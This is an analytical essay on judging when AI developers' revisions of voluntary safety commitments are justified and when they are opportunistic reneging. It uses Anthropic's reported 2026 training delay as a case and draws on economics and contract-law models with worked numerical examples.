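# Telling justified revision from opportunistic reneging on AI safety commitments

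## What do developers promise, and why might they go back on it?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on more capable successors. The company's chief executive explained the reasons in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He described the measures as first steps towards rules he would like governments to impose on leading developers, and said Anthropic hoped to formalise the measures over time.

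The companies that build the most capable AI systems say openly that those systems could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could escape human control. These companies now commonly promise to do more about safety as the systems become more capable. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the company that made one can usually rewrite it. It may have good reasons to do so, such as a danger turning out smaller than people feared or a line of safety research leading nowhere. It may also simply find the promise too expensive to keep. A developer will tend to cite the good reasons in either case, and outsiders seldom have the information to contradict it.

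When Anthropic announced its November measures, it had completed some but not others. Headlines about 100 relocated staff blurred this distinction. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Most came from the teams responsible for pre-training (the first stage of building a model), reinforcement learning (later training by reward) and inference (running the finished model). Anthropic was still moving another 100 or more employees, as Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* confirms. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic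 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model (a model near the limit of current capability) and had recently paused the general release of new ones.

Anthropic had already moved the start of pre-training from November to January, and it promised to extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The company says no incident prompted the decision. The 14-day wait, which Mathur reports that Anthropic calls an experiment, had yet to take effect. It will apply after the training of each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, and its chief executive proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

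Even the finished part rests largely on Anthropic's word. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The post still concludes, with good reason, that some delay occurred. On 26 October, Anthropic told investors in the registration document for its share listing that it had chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. The filing is therefore better evidence than the essay, though it doesn't confirm the dates.

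### The forms a promise can take

A developer can promise a *safety reallocation*, which is a shift of research staff, AI research labour or computing power from capabilities work (making AI systems able to do more) to safety work (making them less likely to cause harm). A developer's *safety share* is the fraction of its research labour or computing power that goes to safety work. The November staff moves are a safety reallocation, but the number of people moved is not enough to calculate the company's safety share. An outsider would also need to know how many researchers the company employs, how many of them already worked on safety, and whether it hired replacements for the teams that lost people.

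The simplest promise is to give safety work a fixed share of resources. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research. Anyone with access to the developer's accounts could check such a pledge by division, provided the developer had said what counts as safety work and what total the share is taken from.

A developer can instead promise a share that rises at a trigger, an observable condition that brings the promise into force. For example, it might promise to go from 10% to 40% once its models can carry out half of its research projects unaided. This requires little today and directs effort to the period when the danger is greatest. But the condition is met just when the new capability is most valuable commercially, and the developer itself often measures whether it has been met.

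Some promises state only a general intention, with no number. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. He was describing the past, but developers phrase their plans in the same way. A safety share of 40% is a substantial fraction, and 15% arguably is too, so a company could cut its share from 40% to 15% without breaking its word.

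Anthropic's waiting period is closest to the triggered form. For two weeks after a new frontier model is ready, any research the model does must be on safety and security, while older models can continue capabilities research. The November essay also contains a promise whose trigger is far harder to observe, because it is the developer's own belief. Amodei writes that he believes it possible to build AI safely and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he would notice that safe development had become impossible, or why he would then stop. Outsiders also couldn't tell from continued building alone that the company had broken its promise, since it would be right to continue if its belief hadn't changed.

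More formal triggers appear in *safety frameworks*, the published policies in which developers state which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The basic unit is an if-then commitment, which says that if a model shows a given dangerous ability, the company will have a given safeguard in place or hold the model back. These documents mostly cover safeguards and releases, and a promise about the safety share may appear only in a blog post or an essay. The frameworks are also provisional by design. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared the early ones to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company tries out and improves. He suggested that critics look less at their lack of rigour and more at how often companies revise them and whether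 they resolve the questions they leave open. If he is right, a revision such as Anthropic's of February 2026, which removed a commitment to pause, does not prove bad faith. But when everyone expects a policy to change, a company that changes it for the wrong reasons can hide them more easily. It also matters which document contains the promise. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and thezvi takes the two documents as a sign that Anthropic will write one text to satisfy the law and another to state what it actually intends.

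### The labour that a developer would redirect

Until recently, a safety reallocation involved people and chips. It now also involves AI systems, because they do a growing share of the research. The best outside measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which Anthropic invited to review its internal data and interview its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers believe help from AI accounts for much of the acceleration. According to Tech Trenches, METR's 5 November report gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. By Anthropic's own index, Claude is "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up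 from under 1% in February.

Neither figure measures AI's share of labour. METR measured a rate of improvement, and most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, with little from AI working alone. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The 26% is a company's rating of its own work. Still, both figures suggest that AI labour is a large enough resource for a promise about it to matter. Moving a researcher to another team takes weeks and colleagues notice, but a company can move AI labour by changing which jobs its computers run, and can undo the change the same afternoon. A developer could therefore keep a promise about AI labour easily, or abandon it with few people noticing. The promise's scope is also flexible because, as Tech Trenches observes of the 14-day rule, Anthropic itself decides what is capabilities work and what is exempt.

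### Who acts on the promise

Several groups make decisions partly on the strength of what a developer has promised, and most of those decisions are hard to take back.

Staff are the clearest example of people who rely on developers' promises. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. thezvi suspects that some candidates name such practices to fit in, which would make the effect look bigger than it is. But employees do have concerns about AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Someone with such concerns who chooses an employer for its safety promises has already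 given up other offers by the time those promises fall due. A forum discussion, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, summarises a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders misled early investors and staff and quietly walked back safety commitments. The critic also argues that potential recruits should treat the company as an ordinary competitor in the race for capabilities. These are allegations, but they illustrate how investors and staff can rely on a developer's promises.

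Investors decide whether to buy and at what price. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and WPXI reports that they rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved of caution.

Rivals decide whether to match the promise. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt each other's good practices because they compete for recruits and sometimes for customers. But a rival that slows down in response loses ground if the first company speeds up again. Regulators decide whether voluntary measures are enough or they need to legislate. If a legislature shelves a bill because of a promise, reviving it may take years. Members of the public choose which products to use and how hard to press their representatives, usually with less information than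 the other groups have.

### Time inconsistency

Because these people act before the developer has to keep its promise, the promise can be sincere when the developer makes it and unattractive when the time comes to keep it. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, in which a plan that is best when announced is no longer what the planner prefers when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, showed that a government that picks the best policy afresh at each date can end up with worse results than one that binds itself to a rule. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will not pay for dams. People who expect it to relent build anyway, and once the houses are there, protecting them is the best course, so the government builds the dams. The government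 need not be weak-willed or badly informed to reverse itself, because its original plan was the best one available until people built there.

The same thing can happen to a developer. This year it announces a safety share of 40% for next year. It expects a product race with its rivals but still thinks 40% is right. Next year the race arrives as expected, and the developer prefers 30%, even though nothing about the risk has changed.

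A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change in the developer's character. Let *e* be the share that outsiders expect and *s* the share that the developer delivers, both in per cent, and let the developer's payoff be 10*e* − ½(*s* − 30)². The first term is the benefit of outsiders' trust, which brings recruits, patient regulators and rivals who hold back. The second is what the developer loses by departing from 30%, the share that suits it best during the race. If the developer can bind itself, outsiders expect what it will deliver, so *e* equals *s* and the payoff is highest at 40%. But once outsiders have acted, *e* is fixed, so the developer can influence only the second term and its best choice is 30%.

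| Case | Share expected | Share delivered | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer binds itself to 40% | 40 | 40 | 350 |
| Outsiders believe in 40%, and the developer delivers 30% | 40 | 30 | 400 |
| Outsiders see the change coming | 30 | 30 | 300 |

Going back on the promise gains the developer 50 if outsiders trusted it. If they expected the developer to go back on it, the developer is 50 worse off than if it had been able to bind itself, which is the result that Kydland and Prescott found for governments. The *temptation* is the gap between the 30% that the developer wants when the promise falls due and the 40% that it would have chosen in advance for the same circumstances, which is ten percentage points. If the developer had decided at the outset on 40% in quiet times and 30% in a race, cutting to 30% in a race would follow its plan and the temptation would be zero.

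Anthropic has clear commercial reasons to go back on a safety commitment. Its chief executive calls a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Its registration document warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Scripps News reports that he described the setbacks in launching models as "costly delays", and that the company's market value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion. None of this shows that Anthropic will give way, and it might extend its delay in January. But if it starts training then and says that its safeguards are ready, outsiders couldn't tell from that statement alone whether the safeguards were ready or the company was reacting to a rival's release of a better model.

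## What makes a revision justified?

Outsiders judging a decision like the one Anthropic faces in January need a standard for which reasons justify departing from a promise. Economists have developed such a standard for governments that borrow abroad. These governments resemble a developer that has made a voluntary promise, because no higher authority can make them repay.

### Excusable default and repudiation

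In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck (1985) try to explain three broad patterns among governments that fail to repay. Governments default in times that outsiders can recognise as bad. They usually default on only part of the debt, and they can usually borrow again soon afterwards.

Grossman and Van Huyck explain these facts by supposing that governments and their lenders understood from the start that repayment would depend on circumstances. If a loan were an unconditional promise to repay, every default would be a breach, and lenders who had just lost money to a government would have little reason to trust it again. In their account, a government commits an *excusable default* when it pays less in bad times, as its lenders knew it might, and *repudiation* when it pays less than they had understood it would pay in those circumstances.

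Grossman and Han (1999), in *Sovereign debt and consumption smoothing*, give a simpler version of the model, which a few invented numbers make concrete. A country borrows 70 each year, keeps the money in safe assets and settles up once it knows its income. Interest rates are zero, and lenders expect the country to follow this schedule:

| Year | Chance | Income | Understood repayment | Left to spend if it pays | Left to spend if it pays nothing |
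|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Poor | 15% | 60 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Disastrous | 5% | 20 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

On average the country repays 70, the amount it borrowed. In good years the lenders collect 80, and the extra 10 covers their losses in the other years. They forgive a shortfall in a poor year because they expected it and have already charged for it. The shortfall also gives them no reason to think the country will pay less in the next good year.

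Lenders accept a payment of 40 in a poor year, but the same payment in a good year would be repudiation. It would show them that the country does not follow the schedule, and in the model they then refuse to lend to it again. The country is most tempted to repudiate in good years, when it owes most and would gain most by keeping the money. It pays as long as losing future loans would cost it more, and where that threat is too weak, lenders offer smaller loans. Bulow and Rogoff object that a country able to insure itself against bad years would have little to fear from losing its loans. Grossman and Han reply that such insurance does not seem to exist.

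The historical evidence only partly supports the model. *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (Tomz and Wright, 2007) found a surprisingly weak link between low output and default from 1820 to 2004, so hard times probably do not account for every default. The model's account of the return to borrowing has better support. According to *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (2009), countries appeared to regain access to capital markets faster after several crises in the series that began with Russia's default in 1998 than they had before. The model also assumes that lenders can see what kind of year the country has had, whereas outsiders often cannot see how dangerous a developer's systems are. That makes it harder to classify a particular case, but the distinction between justified revision and reneging does not depend on what outsiders can observe.

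### The advance-endorsement test

A developer usually announces a single figure without saying what it will do in other circumstances. Contracts leave similar gaps. In *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?*, Shavell (2005) assumes that when a contract does not address an event, a party's moral duty depends on what the contract would have required if it had. He imagines a firm that agrees to clear snow from a driveway and then has its equipment stolen. Clearing the driveway is worth $200 to the householder and normally costs the firm $50, but would cost it $500 with rented equipment. No price would have suited both sides in that event, so they would have agreed to excuse the firm.

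The same reasoning gives a test for developers. Departing from a promise is a *justified revision* if the developer, when it made the promise, would have endorsed an exception for the present circumstances had it foreseen them. If the developer did foresee them and promised without an exception, the departure fails the test.

The test should also require that the developer would have been willing to announce the exception along with the promise, even if doing so made recruits, regulators and rivals trust it less. Shavell's householder can refuse a clause she dislikes, but most people who rely on a developer's promise never negotiate it, and in private the developer might have welcomed any exception that saved it money.

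*Opportunistic reneging* is a departure driven by the pressure that the developer made the promise to resist, so a revision can be unjustified without being opportunistic. The philosopher Richard Holton draws a similar line for personal resolutions in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*. He defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires he expects to have later, and weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in the face of those desires. Someone who drops a resolution because he now thinks its premise was false is not weak-willed, even if he is unreasonable to think so, unless the desire itself produced the new belief. By the same logic, a developer that cuts safety work because of a badly designed test has made an unjustified revision, but it has reneged opportunistically only if commercial pressure led it to accept the test.

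### Lower risk, difficulty and profit

Suppose a developer has promised to devote 40% of its work to safety once its models can do half of its research unaided. It chose that figure by comparing the value of safety work with the value of the capabilities work it displaces. One more percentage point of safety work is worth *R* − *s*, where *R* is the size of the danger and *s* is the share already devoted to safety, so each point is worth less than the one before. Each point also displaces capabilities work worth *c*. The developer adds safety work until the two values are equal, at *s* = *R* − *c*. If *R* is 70 and *c* is 30, the best share is 40%.

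Three discoveries could each bring the best share down to 30%. Tests might show that the danger is smaller, so that *R* is 60. Capabilities work might become more profitable, so that *c* is 40. Or safety work might hit a bottleneck, such as limited space in a secure testing facility, so that any labour beyond 30% would be idle. A developer that simply recalculated its best share every year would treat all three alike, because the cut is the same size in each case. Distinguishing them requires considering the purpose of the promise.

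Evidence of lower risk easily passes the test. The developer promised more safety work because it expected more danger, and it could have announced an exception in case the danger proved smaller without making the promise less credible. But the evidence must concern the danger that the promise addressed. For example, a finding that models are poor at helping people make biological weapons doesn't justify cutting research on keeping models under control.

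The bottleneck is also a valid reason to revise the promise, since idle researchers make nobody safer, but it excuses less than it may seem to. A developer that cared about the promise's purpose would spend the freed resources on fixing the bottleneck if it could, for example by building a second testing facility. If only time would help, it might wait. If it instead moved the researchers to capabilities work and finished its next model sooner, the queue for testing would get longer. Difficulty in the broader sense, where safety research is harder than anyone hoped but more effort still produces progress, may even be a reason to raise the safety share.

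A higher payoff from capabilities work does not by itself justify revising a safety commitment. A promise that takes effect when a condition is met tends to come due just when capabilities work is most rewarding. An exception for high payoffs would therefore apply nearly every time the promise did, and few people would have relied on a promise with that exception. A borrowing country is in a similar position in a good year, when it owes the most and has the most to gain by not paying.

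A developer sometimes has a further argument for revising a commitment. It might argue that capabilities work could produce a model that finds and repairs software flaws before attackers can use them. That is a claim that the work lowers risk, and the developer should produce evidence for it. Or the developer might be about to run out of money. A bankrupt company does no safety research, so the developer could have announced an exception for insolvency in advance, much as lenders accept that a country will pay nothing in a disastrous year. The same argument does not justify an exception for slower growth.

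### Competition

A rival's progress is harder to classify as a reason for revision. It gives a developer more to gain from capabilities work, which doesn't justify revising a safety promise, but it can also change what the promise achieves. A developer makes such a promise to reduce danger in the world, and its restraint may reduce that danger very little if a less careful company builds the same thing a month later.

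Some recent theory supports this defence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that decide when to race and when to pause while a disaster threatens both. In the paper's pattern of restraint, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until its capabilities exceed the safe level by a chosen distance, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. How much restraint makes sense depends on a firm's position, so a developer planning ahead might sensibly have made its promise depend on that too. Anthropic has since done so. Its revised policy, as quoted in *Silent Revision* (2026), promises delay only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

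However, every developer knew about the competition when it made its promise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites 2016 work by Armstrong and colleagues showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Without competition, a developer would have much less need to promise a safety share, because it could take as long as it liked. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. If real developers behave similarly, a company that revises its promise because it has fallen behind is doing so when the promise is most needed.

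International law is strict about changes that the parties foresaw. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* explains that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty because circumstances have fundamentally changed, but only in exceptional cases. The draft text in *Comments on the 1968 Draft Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) required that the parties had not foreseen the change and that the original circumstances had been an essential basis of their consent. A developer that justifies a revision by citing ordinary competition would struggle to show that it had not foreseen the change.

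Competition may sometimes justify a revision. Shavell points out that a contract to clear snow more than five inches deep formally applies whatever else happens, including a theft that neither side thought about. Similarly, a developer may have foreseen competition in general but not a particular action by a rival. Whether a revision is justified then depends on whether keeping the promise would still reduce the danger, which depends on how the harm would come about.

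If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone plan an attack, a second developer's safeguards against giving the same help may stop almost nobody. The developer can then plausibly claim that it adds little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, objects that clauses built on this claim tie safety standards to industry practice rather than to the size of the risk.

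A rival's carelessness is hardly an excuse for breaking a promise that makes accidents with a developer's own systems less likely. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year if it keeps its promise and a 2% chance if it does not, while a careless rival has a 10% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 10.9% with the promise and 11.8% without it. Keeping the promise therefore lowers the danger by 0.9 percentage points, almost as much as the one point it would if the rival did not exist.

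The figures change if keeping the promise makes the rival more dangerous. Customers might leave for the rival, which grows faster and tests less, so that its chance of an accident rises to 12%. The chance of at least one accident is then 12.9% if the developer keeps its promise and 11.8% if it breaks it. A developer that had foreseen this could have endorsed an exception in good conscience. But it would need evidence of the effect on the rival, and keeping the promise may instead make the rival safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses alone can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Evidence about rivals is also hard to get, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

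The developer's case for revising its promise is strongest if a rival has already made the same dangerous ability widely available, or if there is good evidence that the promise is driving business to someone less careful. It also helps if the developer said when it made the promise that it could do so because it was ahead, and if it now relaxes only the part that the rival has made pointless. The charge of reneging is stronger if the danger comes from the developer's own systems and all it stands to lose is revenue or rank. It is stronger still if the developer had presented the promise as an example for rivals to follow, since it must have expected some not to follow at once. And if leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says of those in the US, a rival drawing level is an ordinary event that any serious promise would have had to survive.

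### Hard cases

Real decisions seldom rest on a single clear reason. Unless stated otherwise, the developer in each of the six invented cases below has promised a safety share of 40%.

A developer may have mixed motives for a revision. Suppose it obtains good evidence that the danger is smaller than it feared, and in the same week a rival launches a better product. The board cuts the safety share to 30% and records both reasons. The cut is justified if the evidence would have supported it without the launch, even if the board was relieved to have the extra staff. But suppose the evidence had been available for eight months and nobody looked at it until the launch. Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it, and thinks a resolution gives a person reason not to reconsider it because of the very desires it was meant to resist. On that view, the board should not have reconsidered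 because of the launch, but once it did, the evidence still supported the cut. An outsider might reasonably wonder whether the board would look as promptly at evidence of greater danger.

A developer promises to have 50% of its researchers working on safety within a year, but can find useful safety work for only 20%. If it learned this after making the promise, it has met a bottleneck and may fall short, provided that it does what it can. If it knew all along, it has learned nothing that could justify a revision. Moving the other 30% into idle safety posts would still be pointless, and Holton similarly faults people who stubbornly persist in foolish resolutions. The developer was wrong to make the promise, because people took jobs or held back from legislating in reliance on a target it knew was unrealistic.

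A developer can also depart from a promise by reinterpreting it. Suppose it leaves the wording untouched but starts to count work on making its chatbot follow customers' instructions as safety work. It still reports 40%, but the work it used to count as safety has fallen to 25%. This change has to pass the same test as any other departure. Contract lawyers face a similar problem in disputes over good faith. Feinman describes a long debate between two views of that duty. One is Steven Burton's "foregone opportunities" approach, under which a party acts in bad faith if it uses the discretion a contract leaves it to take back an opportunity it gave up by signing. The developer gave up the chance to put those researchers on product work, and the new definition gives it back. The developer would have a stronger case if it had evidence that the newly counted work reduces the danger the promise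 was about.

A developer can have good reason to reduce a commitment and still reduce it too far. Suppose the evidence supports a cut from 40% to 30%, but the developer cuts to 15%. Grossman and Van Huyck's model covers this case, because its lenders forgive a reduced repayment only if it fits the circumstances, and only the worst circumstances excuse paying nothing. By that standard, only ten points of the developer's cut are justified. Whether the other fifteen are opportunistic depends on why the developer made them. The developer can truthfully cite new evidence for its decision, so critics should compare the size of the cut with the strength of the evidence.

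A revision can be an honest mistake. Suppose a developer runs a weak test, concludes in good faith that its models are safe, and moves half of its safety researchers to other work. Better tests available at the time would have shown that the danger remained. The revision was unjustified, but it was not opportunistic unless the developer chose the weak test to get the answer it wanted. The developer needs better tests rather than more resolve to keep its commitments.

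A developer can keep a promise just for show. Suppose it has promised to keep 40% of its researchers on safety, then learns that its main line of safety research has failed. It leaves them on that research anyway because a visible cut would look bad. The developer has kept its promise, and outsiders who check only the number will be satisfied. But when it made the promise, it would have agreed to an exception for this case. It should now either find those researchers safety work that helps or say openly that it cannot.

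### Whether grounds matter or only effects

A sceptic might say that outsiders should assess the danger and ignore the developer's reasons, because a safety share of 30% leaves people equally safe whatever the board was thinking. This is correct for the danger at that moment, since a cut may prove harmless or disastrous whether the reason for it was good or bad.

Nobody can directly measure how much devoting a smaller share of resources to safety adds to the chance of a disaster that has not happened. A developer that cites lower risk or a bottleneck is making a claim about effects that others can examine, while one that cites profit has given no reason to think the effects are acceptable.

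Shavell's argument also implies that we don't need to examine a party's reasons for breaking a contract if it must fully compensate the other side. Its willingness to pay shows that performance would have cost more than it was worth to the other side. When compensation is low or absent, breaking the contract shows much less, so we have to look at the reasons. This applies to a developer that drops a voluntary promise, because it ordinarily pays nothing to the people it exposes to risk.

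People do seem to judge broken agreements this way. Shavell asked 41 people to rate the ethics of a renovator who abandons a kitchen job after equipment prices rise sharply, on a scale from 1 (definitely unethical) to 5 (definitely ethical). The average score was 3.0 when respondents read that the two sides would have agreed to cancel in that event, and 1.56 when they read that the two sides would have kept the contract in force. The survey was small and limited to a kitchen renovation, and it shows how people judge a breach without proving that they are right.

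The better reason to care about the grounds for a revision is that they help predict what the developer will do next. Lenders who receive 40 have the same amount of money whether the year was good or poor, but if it was good, they have also learned that the borrower will not keep to the schedule. Likewise, a developer that cut its safety share because the danger fell has reason to restore it if the danger rises. If it made the same cut because a rival launched a product, a researcher deciding whether to join its safety team should expect another cut at the next launch.

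## Why not make the promise unbreakable?

An unbreakable promise would stop a developer from giving in to commercial pressure, but it would also prevent justified revisions. A developer could, for example, sign over a fixed share of its computing power to an independent safety institute, under a contract it has no right to end. Time inconsistency would then do no harm, because the developer's later preferences would no longer affect the outcome. But if safety research hit a bottleneck, the institute would keep computing power it could not use.

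Economists have studied this choice mainly in central banks. A central bank wants people to expect low inflation, because employers and workers then agree on modest wage rises. Once they have signed their contracts, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper for firms, which hire more people. Even a well-meaning bank is therefore tempted to create it. Workers who see this coming demand higher wages, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The bank's announcement of low inflation corresponds to the developer's promised safety share, and the workers correspond to the recruits, regulators and rivals who act on the promise.

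### What a rigid rule gives up

A *rule* fixes in advance what a central bank will do, while *discretion* lets it decide when the time comes. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, gives the example of an instruction to hold inflation at 2%. No sensible government would want its central bank to obey that instruction during a bank run or a war, so it would want to allow justified exceptions. But an exception loose enough to cover unforeseen disasters could also let the bank help the government win re-election.

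Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, compare a rigid rule with discretion in a simple model. Let *k* be the gap between the output that society wants and the output that wage-setters aim for, which is the source of the bank's temptation, and let *V* be the variance of shocks to the economy. If society cares equally about output and stable prices, and the bank controls inflation exactly, the average loss is *k*² + *V* under a rigid rule of zero inflation and 2*k*² + *V*/2 under discretion. Discretion halves the damage from shocks, but the inflation that people come to expect adds another *k*². Discretion is therefore better when *V* is more than twice *k*². The choice is hard for AI developers because they face strong commercial pressure, which favours the rule, and a technology that often surprises them, which favours discretion.

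In principle, a rule could state the right response to every shock, which would reduce the loss to *k*² + *V*/2. Flood and Isard doubt that anyone could write such a rule for rare events, such as wars and market panics. After the October 1987 stock market crash, for example, people broadly agreed that central banks should supply money to the financial system, but nobody could say with confidence how much to leave there once prices had settled. A central bank could keep revising a complicated rule as it learned more, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether it was following the rule.

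Policymakers are also reluctant to adopt rigid rules. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, name the cost of reneging as a key reason governments hold back from strong commitments on exchange rates. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, show that delay can be rational even for a policymaker who thinks the rule is better on average. In their numerical example, following the rule forever always beats using discretion forever. But the commitment is irreversible, and a policymaker who waits can still make it next year. The policymaker therefore puts off committing whenever the current shock is large, which is about 30% of the time. Raising the variance of the shocks by a tenth increases that to about 35%. A developer that is unsure what its next models will be able to do has a similar reason to put off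 an unbreakable promise, so the people who want one may get no promise at all.

Haubrich and Ritter also point out that governments can rarely, if ever, make a truly irrevocable commitment. Countries could leave the gold standard, which tied their currencies to a fixed amount of gold, and sometimes did. According to Lohmann, the standard was so simple that leaving it was extraordinarily costly for their economies. A developer could likewise end up breaking an "unbreakable" promise in court or through bankruptcy, with much more damage than if it had planned for exceptions.

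### Putting a price on departure

Flood and Isard combine a simple rule for normal circumstances with discretion for rare, large shocks. This is an *escape clause*, a provision that permits departure from a rule in stated circumstances, usually at a cost or after a check. In their model, the bank incurs a fixed cost whenever it overrides the rule. If the cost is "large enough but not too large", the bank overrides the rule only when the shock is large. In the case they work through, society gives output and prices equal weight, and the shock is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. The mixture then does better than either the rigid rule or discretion alone, provided that *k* is smaller than the largest possible shock.

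An invented example shows how this could work for an AI developer. The best safety share is the one the developer would have chosen in advance for the circumstances that arise. Suppose it is 0.40 (40%) with probability 0.9, but only 0.10 with probability 0.1, when safety research hits a bottleneck. In either case, when the time comes, commercial pressure makes the developer want a share 0.10 below the best one, and this gap is its temptation. The loss is the squared difference between the share it delivers and the best share, so one large error is worse than several small ones.

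A developer with full discretion delivers 0.30 in the ordinary case and nothing in the rare one. It misses the best share by 0.10 each time, so its average loss is 0.0100. If it must make one unbreakable promise, it does best to promise 0.37, the average of the two best shares weighted by how often each case occurs. It then misses by 0.03 in the ordinary case and by 0.27 in the rare one, for an average loss of 0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.0729 = 0.0081. The rigid promise is better than none, but nearly all of its loss comes from the rare case, which occurs one time in ten.

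Now suppose the developer promises 0.40 and incurs a penalty of 0.04 if it delivers anything else. It will break the promise if the squared distance between 0.40 and the share it now wants is greater than 0.04. In the ordinary case it wants 0.30, so breaking the promise would gain it only 0.01, and it delivers 0.40. In the rare case it wants zero, so breaking the promise gains it 0.16, and it delivers zero. That is 0.10 less than the best share, which adds a loss of 0.01 to the penalty, for a total of 0.05. Since this happens one time in ten, the average loss is 0.0050.

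| Arrangement | Share delivered, ordinary case | Share delivered, rare case | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.0100 |
| Unbreakable promise of 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.0081 |
| Promise of 0.40, breakable at a cost of 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.0050 |
| Ideal promise covering both cases | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

Any penalty between 0.01 and 0.16 makes the developer keep its promise in the ordinary case and break it in the rare one. This range is useful because nobody could calculate the right penalty for a real developer to two decimal places. Outsiders also don't need to know which case has occurred, since the developer reveals it by choosing whether to accept the penalty.

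A cost near the top of that range is wasteful, however, because the developer still incurs it in the rare case when departing is right. Above about 0.071, the breakable promise does worse than the rigid one. These results depend on where the cost goes. Flood and Isard assume that the bank bears it and that society as a whole loses nothing. If the developer paid a fine that funded useful work elsewhere, the payment would not be an overall loss, and the average loss would be 0.0010 anywhere in the range.

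The clause fails if the temptation grows too large. In the ordinary case, the developer gains the square of its temptation by breaking the promise, which exceeds the penalty of 0.04 once the temptation is above 0.20. At a temptation of 0.25, the developer breaks its promise every time, delivering 0.15 in the ordinary case and nothing in the rare one. The average loss is then about 0.097, compared with 0.057 if there were no promise and therefore no penalty. The loss under an unbreakable promise is still only 0.0081, because temptation has no effect on it. A penalty that looks large enough when a developer makes its promise may therefore be too small a few years later if capabilities work has become much more profitable.

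Flood and Isard warn that their argument doesn't support announcing a rule and then not taking it seriously, as they think some central banks had done. Many banks had set their money supply targets as ranges, or had announced targets for several measures of money that they couldn't easily control separately. Elected politicians regularly questioned central bankers, but questioning is unlikely to restrain a bank with no clear rule to break. A developer that promises only "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to safety work has no clear rule to break either, so it would rarely face the penalty for departing from its promise.

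### Why cutting should cost more than raising

In real life the best share could take more than two values. If the promise is still 0.40 and the penalty for breaking it is still 0.04, the developer breaks it whenever the share it wants is more than 0.20 away from 0.40. The developer always wants 0.10 less than the best share, so it cuts safety work once the best share falls below 0.30, which is 0.10 under the promise, but raises it only once the best share exceeds 0.70, which is 0.30 over. If models became more dangerous and the best share rose to 0.65, the developer would stay at 0.40 and could truthfully say it was keeping its promise.

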